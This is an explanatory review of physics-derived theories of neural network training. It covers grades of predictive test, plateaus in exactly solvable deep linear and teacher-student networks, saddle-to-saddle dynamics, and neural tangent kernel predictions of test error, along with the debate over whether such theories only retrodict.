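# Which Physics-Derived Theories of Neural Network Training Have Made Confirmed Predictions

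## What makes a theory of training physical, and what counts as a prediction

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The output depends on the input and on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers found procedures that work very well, largely by trial and error, but there is still no accepted theory of why they work or what a given training run will produce. Since the 1980s, physicists have tried to develop one using methods first developed for gases, magnets and moving bodies. Some of their theories have predicted numbers that experimenters then measured in working networks. Others describe results that were already known, or borrow terms from physics and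 add little else.

### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

Training needs a dataset of examples and a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. Write θ for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slopes, that is, how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, over and over:

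θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, sets their size. Finding the slopes over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually estimate them from a small random sample, called a batch, and draw a new batch for every step. This version, stochastic gradient descent, adds noise to the path. Settings chosen before training, such as learning rate, batch size, width and depth, are called hyperparameters. The final measure of success is the test loss, which is the loss on examples not used in training.

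Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the update rule amounts to a known equation of motion and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, because billions of weights interact through nonlinear functions in response to data whose structure nobody can yet describe well.

### Five moves borrowed from physics

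A box of gas poses a similar problem, and physicists' ways round it recur in theories of training.

One approach is to solve a simplified model exactly, as physicists do with the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. In the theory of training, one such model is the deep linear network, which keeps the layers but drops the nonlinear function between them. It can compute only linear functions of its input, so it has little practical use. But its weights still multiply one another, which makes its training nonlinear, and under suitable assumptions theorists can write down the whole course of training.

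Theorists also study the limit in which a size, such as a network's width, goes to infinity. In Imbue's podcast transcript *Learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon compares a box of 100 gas particles, where one must track every position and velocity, with a lungful of air, which has so many particles that a simple law relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Similarly, 5 + 1/x is close to 5 when x is large. Simon says a current large language model (a network that predicts text) typically has a width of 10,000, which is large enough that a calculation at infinite width may be informative. Theorists can also shrink the learning rate η towards zero while increasing the number of steps to match, so that the separate jumps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow. The "discretization hypothesis" in Simon and Kunin's paper is that real networks are coarse approximations to infinite ones. The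 paper says the hypothesis would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that no other means could achieve.

When the weights bounce quickly across a steep valley of the loss while drifting slowly along its floor, averaging over the bounces gives an equation for the drift alone. Theorists often handle the noise from small batches in a related way and treat its strength as a temperature.

Symmetry gives exact results more easily. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights that enter a unit and halving those that leave it does not change the output. In mechanics, Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry to a conserved quantity, such as momentum or energy. The same reasoning shows that certain combinations of weights stay constant under gradient flow.

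A theorist can also track a few bulk quantities instead of individual weights, much as an engineer tracks the pressure of a gas instead of its molecules. Two such quantities are the loss and the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives).

A theory of training is physical if it uses one of these kinds of calculation to predict something measurable. Calling a sudden improvement a "phase transition" counts as such a theory only if it comes with a prediction of which quantity should jump and under what conditions.

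### From spin glasses to "learning mechanics"

The exchange between the two fields goes back to the study of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts how the physicist John Hopfield used the theory of these materials in 1982 to build a network that stores memories at the low points of an energy landscape. The network recalls a memory by moving downhill to it. Over the following years, physicists worked out how other simple networks behave on average over random data.

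Most computer scientists instead used statistical learning theory, which is used to prove guarantees. A typical result is a bound on the gap between training loss and test loss, and the bound gets looser as the family of functions a model can represent gets richer. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues exposed a serious problem with this approach by replacing the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and training ordinary networks on them in the ordinary way. One network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labeled training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay posted by LawrenceC. The same kind of network, trained the same way, generalizes well when the labels are true, so no complexity measure that depends only on the family of networks and the training procedure, and not on the data, can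 explain why it generalizes.

That result made it more attractive to study typical behavior and the path that training actually takes, as physicists do. Starting in 2018, theorists solved the training of infinitely wide networks in a special case, and in 2024 the Nobel Prize in Physics recognized the link between the two fields. On 24 April 2026, Imbue (2026), an AI company that funds Simon's research, presented the paper by Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors. They want to unite such work in one discipline called "learning mechanics".

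Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that this discipline is emerging:

- There are simplified settings that theorists can solve exactly.
- Limits such as infinite width expose basic kinds of learning behavior.
- Simple empirical laws hold for bulk quantities. The best known are scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the network, the data and the computation.
- Theorists can separate hyperparameters from one another and explain their effects.
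- Networks with different designs and data show the same phenomena.

They also set conditions for a mature theory. It should start from first principles, make unambiguous quantitative statements that can be checked with simple, repeatable measurements, and have clearly stated limits. They compare the field to physics throughout, but the five lines are not equally strong. An empirical law or a shared phenomenon is a regularity that needs explaining. It suggests that a theory may exist, but it doesn't count as a success for any particular theory.

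### Five grades of test

People can mean very different things when they say a theory agrees with experiment. A model with a single weight θ illustrates this. Suppose its loss is L(θ) = ½sθ², a parabola with sharpness s. The slope at θ is sθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηs)θ. If η = 0.01 and s = 150, the factor 1 − ηs is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and halves its distance from it, and the weight converges. If s = 250, the factor is −1.5 and each step moves the weight further from the minimum. The threshold is where the factor equals −1, at s = 2/η, which is 200 here.

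Suppose a theorist claims that this border governs real networks, so that sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then stays there. We could put this claim to five grades of test.

| Grade | Test | What someone would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fit made afterwards | Record where sharpness levels off at several learning rates, draw the curve c/η through the points and adjust c until it fits |
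| 2 | Agreement with simulations of the same simplified model | Run gradient descent on the parabola and watch it diverge above 2/η |
| 3 | A parameter-free prediction, measured in a realistic network | Train an image classifier at η = 0.01, measure its sharpness and compare it with 200 |
| 4 | Extrapolation to a run not yet made | Publish the figure 400 for a larger network at η = 0.005, then train that network |
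| 5 | A successful intervention | Raise η to 0.02 halfway through a run in order to bring sharpness down to 100, and find it there |

A good fit rules out very few theories. Any theory that makes the plateau inversely proportional to the learning rate and leaves the constant adjustable will fit, whatever mechanism it proposes. With enough adjustable constants, even a formula of the wrong form can match the data.

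Simulating the simplified model rules out theories whose proposed mechanism fails to produce the effect even under their own assumptions. For the parabola, this check adds almost nothing because the algebra is exact. It is more useful when a theory assumes infinite width or drops terms that ought to be small. The second grade ranks above the first because it gives a reason for the number 2. It is weaker in one respect, because it involves no real network, and a theory that correctly describes parabolas may still be wrong about networks.

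A parameter-free prediction tests both the mechanism and the number. The classifier's sharpness could have leveled off at 50, at 1,000, or never. The measured plateau contradicts a rival theory that puts the border at 1/η, and a mathematically sound calculation would also fail if it described something real networks do not do. Hindsight can still weaken the test, because a theorist who already knows where the plateau is can try several simplifications and publish the one that matches it. The resulting formula has no fitted constant, but it is a retrodiction, meaning a derivation of something already known from experiment.

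Testing a theory by extrapolation mostly prevents people from choosing assumptions to fit the result, because the result does not exist yet. It also rules out formulas that hold only in the range already measured.

A rival theory may survive even this if it tracks something that merely accompanies the cause. For example, a theory that sharpness stops rising because the network is running out of things to learn, at a point that happens to vary with the learning rate, might predict every plateau correctly. But it would give no reason to expect sharpness to fall when somebody raises the learning rate mid-run. An intervention counts only if the theory predicts its effect beforehand. A training trick that simply improves results is weaker evidence, since it may work for reasons unrelated to the theory.

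The history of the 2/η border spans more than one of these grades. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on a set of small images, using the full dataset at each step, and found that sharpness climbed to 2/η and hovered at or just above it. Classical optimization theory had given that number long before, without any fitted parameters, so the value of the plateau meets the standard of grade 3. The hovering was surprising, because the parabola predicts runaway growth beyond the border and doesn't explain the climb. Theorists explained the hovering afterwards, so their explanation began as retrodiction.

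### The charge of retrodiction

LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to the learning-mechanics proposal, finds the case that there will be some theory stronger than the case that it will be useful or broad. It says the field has mainly produced more of its own research "to retrodict known empirical phenomena". The review allows one notable exception, rules for scaling hyperparameters such as the maximal update parameterization (μP), but adds that these can also be found by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had told LawrenceC that such academic theories had not been useful in practice for large language models. The review also calls the program unambitious because it offers no hope of working out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

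*Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) made an academic version of the complaint a year earlier. It argues that researchers invent separate hypotheses for each curious effect, including grokking (a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data), although there is little evidence that many of these effects occur in real applications.

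Simon and colleagues concede part of this. They write that no existing framework can reliably predict how steeply loss falls with scale across realistic settings, and that rising sharpness in realistic networks still lacks a quantitative explanation. On usefulness, they answer that a theory of a whole language model is a distant goal, but that "local theories" of single components already help. Their examples include new optimizers (the algorithms that carry out the updates) and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. In the Imbue podcast, Simon says that μP was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that large laboratories have whole teams studying how hyperparameters scale. This seems to conflict with what LawrenceC heard from engineers, but both accounts are anecdotal and give no counts.

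A stronger counterexample comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model for a narrower purpose. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyzes how training on one example shifts a model's output on another. It splits this influence into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and its target, the similarity of the two examples, and a normalization term. Ren treats the resulting influence like a force on a moving body. The analysis explains a counterintuitive side effect of training a model away from unwanted answers. It also had practical use, leading to a method that raised the average scores of several Qwen2.5 language models on mathematics benchmarks. The evidence for the theory falls short of the fifth grade because a better benchmark score is a less strict test than a number stated in advance.

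In another reply, a commenter on the review argued that if sophisticated theories of learning have so much trouble connecting with the best models, the missing complexity is probably in the data, and theorists should study that. LawrenceC was unconvinced. The random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must refer to what the network has to learn, and generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs a theory of data and a theory of learning together.

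Deep learning theory is unfinished, and Simon and colleagues note that major sciences took decades to form. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob compared its present tools to physics before the Second World War, which could explain only fragments of what happens in the sun but was on the right track. LawrenceC replied that physicists of that period already knew what the sun consists of and had a good idea of where its energy comes from. Deep learning theorists have statistical regularities and some rough limiting cases but, in LawrenceC's view, almost nothing comparable to that knowledge. LawrenceC still favors more investment in theory, and asks that ambitious approaches come with either a clear new insight or interesting empirical results. Within days, after reading more of the work that Simon and colleagues cite, LawrenceC reported a slightly more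 positive view, at least of mean-field theory, which describes a very wide network through the statistical distribution of its units.

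## Why learning stalls and then jumps in networks that can be solved exactly

A network's loss often stays nearly constant for a long stretch of training, drops quickly and then levels off again. Theorists can calculate when the drops will come for several simplified networks. In these models, the stalls happen near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Gradient descent moves slowly near these points because the gradient sets the size of each step.

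### Two layers without a nonlinearity

The simplest case is a deep linear network with two layers of weights, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved under two assumptions. The network's output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that their features are uncorrelated and equally variable, gradient flow on the squared error gives

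dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Time t is measured in units that absorb the learning rate. Σ is the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs, so Σ − W₂W₁ is what the network still has to learn. In each equation, the other layer's weights multiply this error, so when both layers' weights are close to zero, neither layer can change quickly and learning stalls.

A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits Σ into separate components. Each links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output with a strength s (here s stands for strength, not sharpness). In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish. The second assumption is that the initial weights are small and already aligned with these components, so that each component passes through the hidden units without disturbing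 the others. Two numbers then describe a component: its strength p in the first layer and q in the second. They follow

dp/dt = q(s − pq)

dq/dt = p(s − pq)

Let a = pq be the amount of the component that the whole network has learned. The product rule gives da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). The difference p² − q² stays constant during training, so layers that start equal stay equal. In that case p² = q² = a, and

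da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing in a limited habitat. At first a grows exponentially at rate 2s, which looks like nothing happening because a is so small. It then rises steeply and levels off at s. Solving for the moment when a reaches s/2, starting from a₀, gives

t = (1/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at a₀ = 0.001, the strong one is half learned at t ≈ 1.04, when the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final value. The weak one is half learned at t ≈ 3.45. Half the summed squared error therefore falls from 8.5 to just under 0.5, stays near that value for a while, and then falls to zero. During the pause, the weights are near a second saddle point, where the network has learned the strong component and none of the weak one.

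Smaller initial weights make the steps sharper. Starting from a₀ = 0.000001, the two half-learning times are 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them doubles from about 2.4 to 5.0. The rise takes no longer. The strong component still goes from 10% to 90% of its final value in 0.55 units of time.

Saxe and colleagues compared this formula with simulations on 32 artificial input patterns, whose target features they generated from a branching tree. Instead of assuming alignment, they started the networks from small random weights. The formula still approximated the learning curves reasonably well, both for a linear network and for one with the S-shaped nonlinear function tanh, although the simulated networks learned somewhat later than predicted. The linear comparison is a test of the second grade, agreement with simulations of the same simplified model. The tanh comparison is a slightly stronger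 test because no constant in the formula was fitted to the result, but the data were artificial, and Saxe and colleagues warn that the match is probably "problem dependent".

### What more layers change

With k layers of weights, each starting at a small strength p₀, the same reasoning gives da/dt = k a^(2−2/k) (s − a). For k = 2 this is the equation above. For k = 3 or more, growth near zero is slower than exponential, and the wait before the first drop is about 1/(s(k − 2)p₀^(k−2)). Reducing p₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the wait 100 times longer with four layers, but only doubles it with two.

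Adding layers need not slow learning if it does not make the initial product of all the layers smaller. Saxe and colleagues predicted that learning time would then level off as layers were added, and that the best learning rate would fall in proportion to 1/depth. Both predictions held when they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The data were real, but the networks were linear, and the researchers had chosen the initial weights to fit the theory.

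Rawal and DeWeese (2026) report in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the dependence on initial weights also holds in networks with smooth nonlinear functions. Near zero, functions such as tanh are almost straight lines, so the network at first behaves much like a linear one. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at normal size, the time to leave the first plateau grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and as 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. Total depth changes only the constant factor. Their experiments agreed closely with this law.

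The same analysis limits the idea of learning in stages. A network with a single output learns several features of the task together as it leaves the first saddle point, in proportions that the task and the data fix in advance. The law also applies only when the average product of input and target is nonzero.

### A student network learning from a teacher

A linear network stalls because its layers multiply each other. Nonlinear networks can also stall because their hidden units are interchangeable. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) analyzes this second cause in a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same type. Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units' outputs, and each unit applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are random and uncorrelated,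 and the student sees a new example at every step.

Saad and Solla track overlaps, which are dot products between the weight vectors of units:

- R measures how closely each student unit matches each teacher unit.
- Q compares the student units with one another, and each with itself.
- T does the same for the teacher units and never changes.

These numbers are enough because, when the network has very many inputs, the weighted sums arriving at all the units follow a joint Gaussian distribution whose variances and covariances are the overlaps. The average error therefore depends only on the overlaps. For three student and three teacher units, 15 changing numbers replace all the student's weights, however many inputs there are. Multiplying the update to a student unit's weights by a teacher unit's weights gives the update to the overlap between the two units. Averaging over input examples then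 gives an equation of motion for that overlap. Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* shows that this equation becomes exact as the number of inputs to the network grows. *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks*, from ICLR Blogposts, gives the derivation step by step.

Swapping two hidden units of the student leaves its output unchanged, so two units with the same weights receive the same update and stay the same. Random initial weights are not exactly equal, but early in training every student unit moves toward the same weights, which overlap equally with all the teacher units. The error then stalls on a plateau. With K units in each network and a small learning rate, the overlap there between any two student units is 1/(2K − 1), and each student–teacher overlap is 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 3, these overlaps are 0.2 and about 0.26,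 and the error stalls at 0.0203.

The compromise is unstable. If a student unit resembles one teacher unit slightly more than the others, its overlap with that unit grows and its overlaps with the others shrink. The difference grows exponentially until each student unit specializes in one teacher unit, and the error then falls to zero. Because the growth is exponential, starting a thousand times closer to perfect symmetry lengthens the plateau only by a fixed amount. Which teacher unit each student unit specializes in depends on the random start. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cautions that this kind of organization within one run does not remove the network's exact permutation symmetry.

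The small-learning-rate calculation also predicts that the plateau lasts for a time proportional to 1/η. Saad and Solla confirmed this, and the overlap of 0.2, by solving their full equations numerically at several learning rates. The student's weight vectors were longer than predicted, which raised the plateau slightly. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* relaxed one assumption by reusing a fixed set of examples, as practitioners do. At small enough learning rates, its simulations quantitatively matched the plateau states calculated for that case. These are again second-grade tests, of a model with artificial inputs and a finite number of hidden units. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) points out the finite number of hidden units in this line of work.

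### From one saddle point to the next

Both models suggest that a network moves from one saddle point to the next, becoming more complex each time. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extended this idea to any layer that adds up the contributions of similar units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a language model component that combines information from different positions in a text).

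Zhang and colleagues start with a narrow network at its lowest possible loss, where the gradient is zero. Adding a unit with zero weights, or splitting a unit into two copies that share its output, gives a wider network that computes the same function. They proved that the wider network's gradient is also zero. This point is generally a saddle, because the wider network could reach a lower loss. They also proved that certain relations between units persist throughout training. For example, equal units stay equal, so a wide network can behave exactly like a narrow one as long as the relation holds. The loss drops in a step when one of these relations breaks. The network then has one more effective unit and moves toward the lowest loss possible at that size.

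These results describe the loss landscape and apply to deep networks too, but they don't guarantee that training follows the route. To study whether it does, Zhang and colleagues analyzed two kinds of two-layer network and found a different mechanism in each.

In linear networks, the steps happen at different times because the components of the data differ in strength, as in the example with strengths 4 and 1. All units grow together along the strongest component first. In networks whose units respond to the square of their weights, the timing of the steps depends on differences in the initial weights. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at t = 49, when a unit that started at 0.01 has only reached about 0.02. A small difference in starting values is therefore enough for one unit to become large while the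 others remain near zero. Networks of this kind include linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without its usual normalizing function.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues checked by simulation:

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together |
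| Components of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

The researchers also predicted an unfamiliar training curve, with a fast initial drop in loss followed by plateaus, for linear networks whose initial weights are large but already amount to only a few effective units. Experiments showed this curve. The evidence is stronger than a fit made afterwards, because the researchers changed the cause and saw the expected effect. It still belongs to the second grade, because the tests used the same simplified networks as the theory and mostly checked whether plateaus would lengthen, shorten or vanish.

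The support is qualitative for other architectures. Small ReLU and convolutional networks paused at a solution that needs only one unit before finding one that needs two. Tanh networks are an exception because their weights line up early in training, as in a linear network, but do not stay aligned on their own, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle point.

### Plateaus and power laws from permutation symmetry

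A paper dated 14 August 2026 begins with the symmetry itself. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, consider a smooth layer of interchangeable units with weights near zero, and expand its output in powers of the weights. They assume that a unit with zero weights has zero gradient, which holds for most common designs. This removes the first-order terms and any second-order terms that mix different units. Because the units are interchangeable, the remaining terms all have the same form:

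f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Tr[M A(x)], where M = WWᵀ

W contains the weights of all the units, one column per unit. M is a summary matrix whose size does not depend on the number of units, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix A(x) contains everything specific to the type of layer. For a two-layer network with tanh units, the formula reduces to the one for a two-layer linear network. For an attention head, only the weights that carry information forward appear at this order, and the weights that determine where the head attends appear at higher orders.

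When the matrices A(x) for different examples share the same principal directions, the amounts learned, z₁, z₂ and so on, follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for competing species. If the features do not compete, each one follows

dz/dt = z(r − Cz)

which is the earlier logistic equation with r = 2s and C = 2. Feature k switches on at a time close to (1/rₖ) ln(1/ε), where ε is its initial size. Plateaus separate these moments when there are few features and ε is small.

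With very many features, the steps can merge into a smooth curve. Suppose the growth rate of feature k falls as k^(−β) and its contribution to the loss falls as k^(−α), with α greater than 1. By time t, measured in units of ln(1/ε), the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/β) features. The loss from the remaining features is then proportional to t^(−(α−1)/β). With α = 2 and β = 1, doubling the training time halves the remaining loss.

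Ziyin and colleagues trained four kinds of layer, including two forms of attention, and a quadratic approximation of each, using random inputs and targets from a quadratic teacher. When the initial weights had a scale of 0.01, each layer's curve almost coincided with that of its approximation under three optimizers. At a scale of 0.2, the curves visibly separated. A tanh network also showed a power law with the predicted exponent when the researchers designed its input features to have the required strengths. An ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input showed no power law.

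That failure shows how much the result depends on the data. Symmetry fixes the form of the equations, but the power-law strengths are an assumption, and Ziyin and colleagues say it is an open question whether realistic data and networks produce them. The derivation also excludes bias terms, normalization layers, and ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The quadratic formula does not account for some plateaus in their own experiments, which they attribute to higher-order terms.

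### Large initial weights and structured data

All these calculations assume that training starts close to a saddle point or to a simpler network. If the two components with strengths 4 and 1 start at a₀ = 0.3 instead of 0.001, their half-learning times are 0.31 and 0.42. The stronger component is still learned first, but the two rises overlap and the loss falls smoothly. In nonlinear networks, large random initial weights can lead to the lazy regime, in which internal representations barely change. But a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a network is in that regime. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear network can learn a simple, low-rank solution with no plateau if its initial weights already have the right number of effective units.

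Structured data can hide a plateau that the theory predicts. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked why plateaus are rare in practice. In 100 runs each, a small ReLU network stalled on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, while another trained on MNIST did not. Yoshida and Okada extended Saad and Solla's equations to correlated inputs and found that the inputs affect learning only through the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each principal direction. Smaller eigenvalues make the plateau longer but also lower, and so harder to see. A wider spread of eigenvalues also makes it less conspicuous. The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST, which is consistent with a visible plateau only on Iris. They suggest that training on MNIST may take place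 on a long, low plateau. Their equations matched simulations of the student–teacher model very well, but explain the behavior on real images only qualitatively.

Rawal and DeWeese recount that experimenters have also seen stepwise loss curves in larger image networks, including residual networks and vision transformers, when they varied the scale of the initial weights or the strength of feature learning. A third-grade test would require predicting when the loss will drop in such a network, and none of the calculations above does this. Simon and colleagues write that each solvable nonlinear model describes only part of the behavior and that no unified framework has emerged. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists as an open problem a proof that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

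## Very wide networks and the order in which they learn

The stalls described in the previous section happen because weights multiply one another. A very wide network can avoid these stalls. If it starts from ordinary random weights, each weight needs to change so little that the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. Theorists can then calculate what the network learns first, how long that takes and how well it will do on new examples.

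### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

Let θ₀ be the initial weights. For small changes in the weights, the network's output on an input x is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient here is that of the output, not of the loss. The right-hand side is linear in θ, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over n training examples with targets y. Gradient flow then changes the weights at the rate −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ), so the output on example i changes at the rate

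df(xᵢ)/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. If the weights barely change, K stays fixed and the equation has an exact solution.

For n training examples, K is a symmetric n × n matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks without changing shape. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ falls as e^(−λt). Theorists call these patterns eigenmodes and the set of eigenvalues the spectrum.

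Suppose a network is trained on two examples with targets 3 and 1, and each input has similarity 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. The eigenmodes are the average of the two outputs, with eigenvalue 1.8, and the difference between them, with eigenvalue 0.2. If both outputs start at zero, the network has learned 83% of the average by t = 1, but only 18% of the difference. The outputs are then 1.85 and 1.49, so the second has overshot its target. By t = 10 they are 2.86 and 1.14. The network first learns what the similar inputs have in common and takes nine times as long to learn what separates them.

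The error in each mode falls fastest at the start of training, without the initial plateau seen in the deep linear network, because the rate depends on a fixed kernel and not on weights that must first grow.

### From the spectrum to the test error

Once a network with a fixed kernel has fitted its training data, it has learned the same function that kernel regression would produce. Kernel regression is a much older method that predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. A theory of how kernel regression generalizes therefore applies to these networks too.

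Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average test error with the replica method, a technique from the physics of spin glasses. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, obtained a consistent result with simpler algebra. Both calculations extend the kernel's eigenmodes from the training examples to all possible inputs. The function to be learned is then a sum of modes, and vᵢ is the amount of mode i that it contains. For noiseless targets and an exact fit to n examples, the procedure has three steps:

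1. Find the number κ for which Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.
2. Compute the "learnability" of each mode, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the test error, which is approximately [n/(n − ΣLᵢ²)] Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ².

The first step is that the learnabilities add up to the number of examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this conservation law exactly, but the error formula relies on an approximation that treats the modes as independent Gaussian variables. Because the total is fixed, a kernel can learn some modes better only by learning others less well.

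For example, suppose a kernel has one strong mode of eigenvalue 1 and 100 weak modes of eigenvalue 0.01, and is trained on ten examples. The first equation gives κ = 0.1. The strong mode then has a learnability of 0.91 and each weak mode 0.09, so the learnabilities sum to ten. If the target is only the strong mode, with vᵢ = 1, the test error is 0.01. If it is a single weak mode, the error is 0.99, barely better than always guessing zero. The kernel and the number of examples are the same in both cases, so predicting the test error requires knowing the target as well as the spectrum.

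Canatar and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using the NTK of a two-layer network. They compared two tasks, distinguishing 0s from 1s and distinguishing 8s from 9s. The tasks have very similar spectra, but the first has more of its target in the leading modes. Test error fell faster on the first task as examples were added, and both measured curves, averaged over 50 trials, closely followed the formula. Curves for another kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, also followed it closely. With noisy labels, the formula correctly predicted that more data would make the error rise for a while before it fell again.

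Those tests used real images, but they used kernel regression rather than a network. When Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on artificial data with 25 input dimensions, the formula held only up to a certain number of examples, beyond which the network's finite width began to affect the results.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of only 500 units each to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The predicted test errors closely matched the measured ones at different dataset sizes. In one of their settings, the agreement remained good down to a width of 20. They adjusted no constant to match the test errors, so this is a test of the third grade, although the networks were small and the tasks easy.

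However, the prediction requires the modes and the target's share of each, and finding these took a numerical analysis of the kernel on a large labeled sample. Researchers call the formula the "omniscient risk estimator" because it assumes full knowledge of the data and the target.

### Predicting the spectrum from the data

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed much of that numerical work. They considered kernels that stay the same when all inputs are rotated together, which include the NTKs of fully connected networks. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the kernel is wide compared with the spread of the data, its modes are nearly Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. Their eigenvalues have a simple form:

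λ = c_ℓ γ₁^(α₁) γ₂^(α₂) …

Here γᵢ is the variance of the data along its i-th principal direction, αᵢ is the polynomial's degree in that direction, ℓ is the total degree, and c_ℓ is a constant that depends on the kernel. Suppose the variances are 0.1 and 0.02 and every c_ℓ is 1. A linear function of the first direction then has eigenvalue 0.1, a linear function of the second 0.02, the square of the first 0.01, and the product of the two 0.002. A lazy network therefore needs 50 times as long to learn the product as to learn the first linear function. Such networks learn simple functions first because each extra factor in a polynomial multiplies its eigenvalue by another small variance.

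Real images are not Gaussian, so Karkada and colleagues treated the formula as a hypothesis. They measured the covariance of each image dataset and used 80,000 labeled samples to estimate how much of each polynomial the target contained. From these they predicted the test error of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and small ImageNet images. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals. The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also gave the number of examples needed to bring the error below 0.5, including the constant factor as well as the rate of growth.

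The researchers also looked for conditions under which the formula fails. It fails when the kernel is too narrow. It also fails for kernels that are not smooth, including the NTK of ReLU networks, when the data vary in too few directions. For those kernels, the researchers rescaled every image to the same length and partly evened out the variances. The formula did worse on MNIST than on more complex image datasets, and worse still on a table of mushroom characteristics, because the MNIST and mushroom data are further from Gaussian.

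### Why some wide networks learn features and others do not

Everything so far assumes that the kernel stays fixed, and whether it does depends on the scale of the network's output. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, for example, the output is the sum of the units' contributions multiplied by a factor. The network must change this output by an amount of order one to learn anything.

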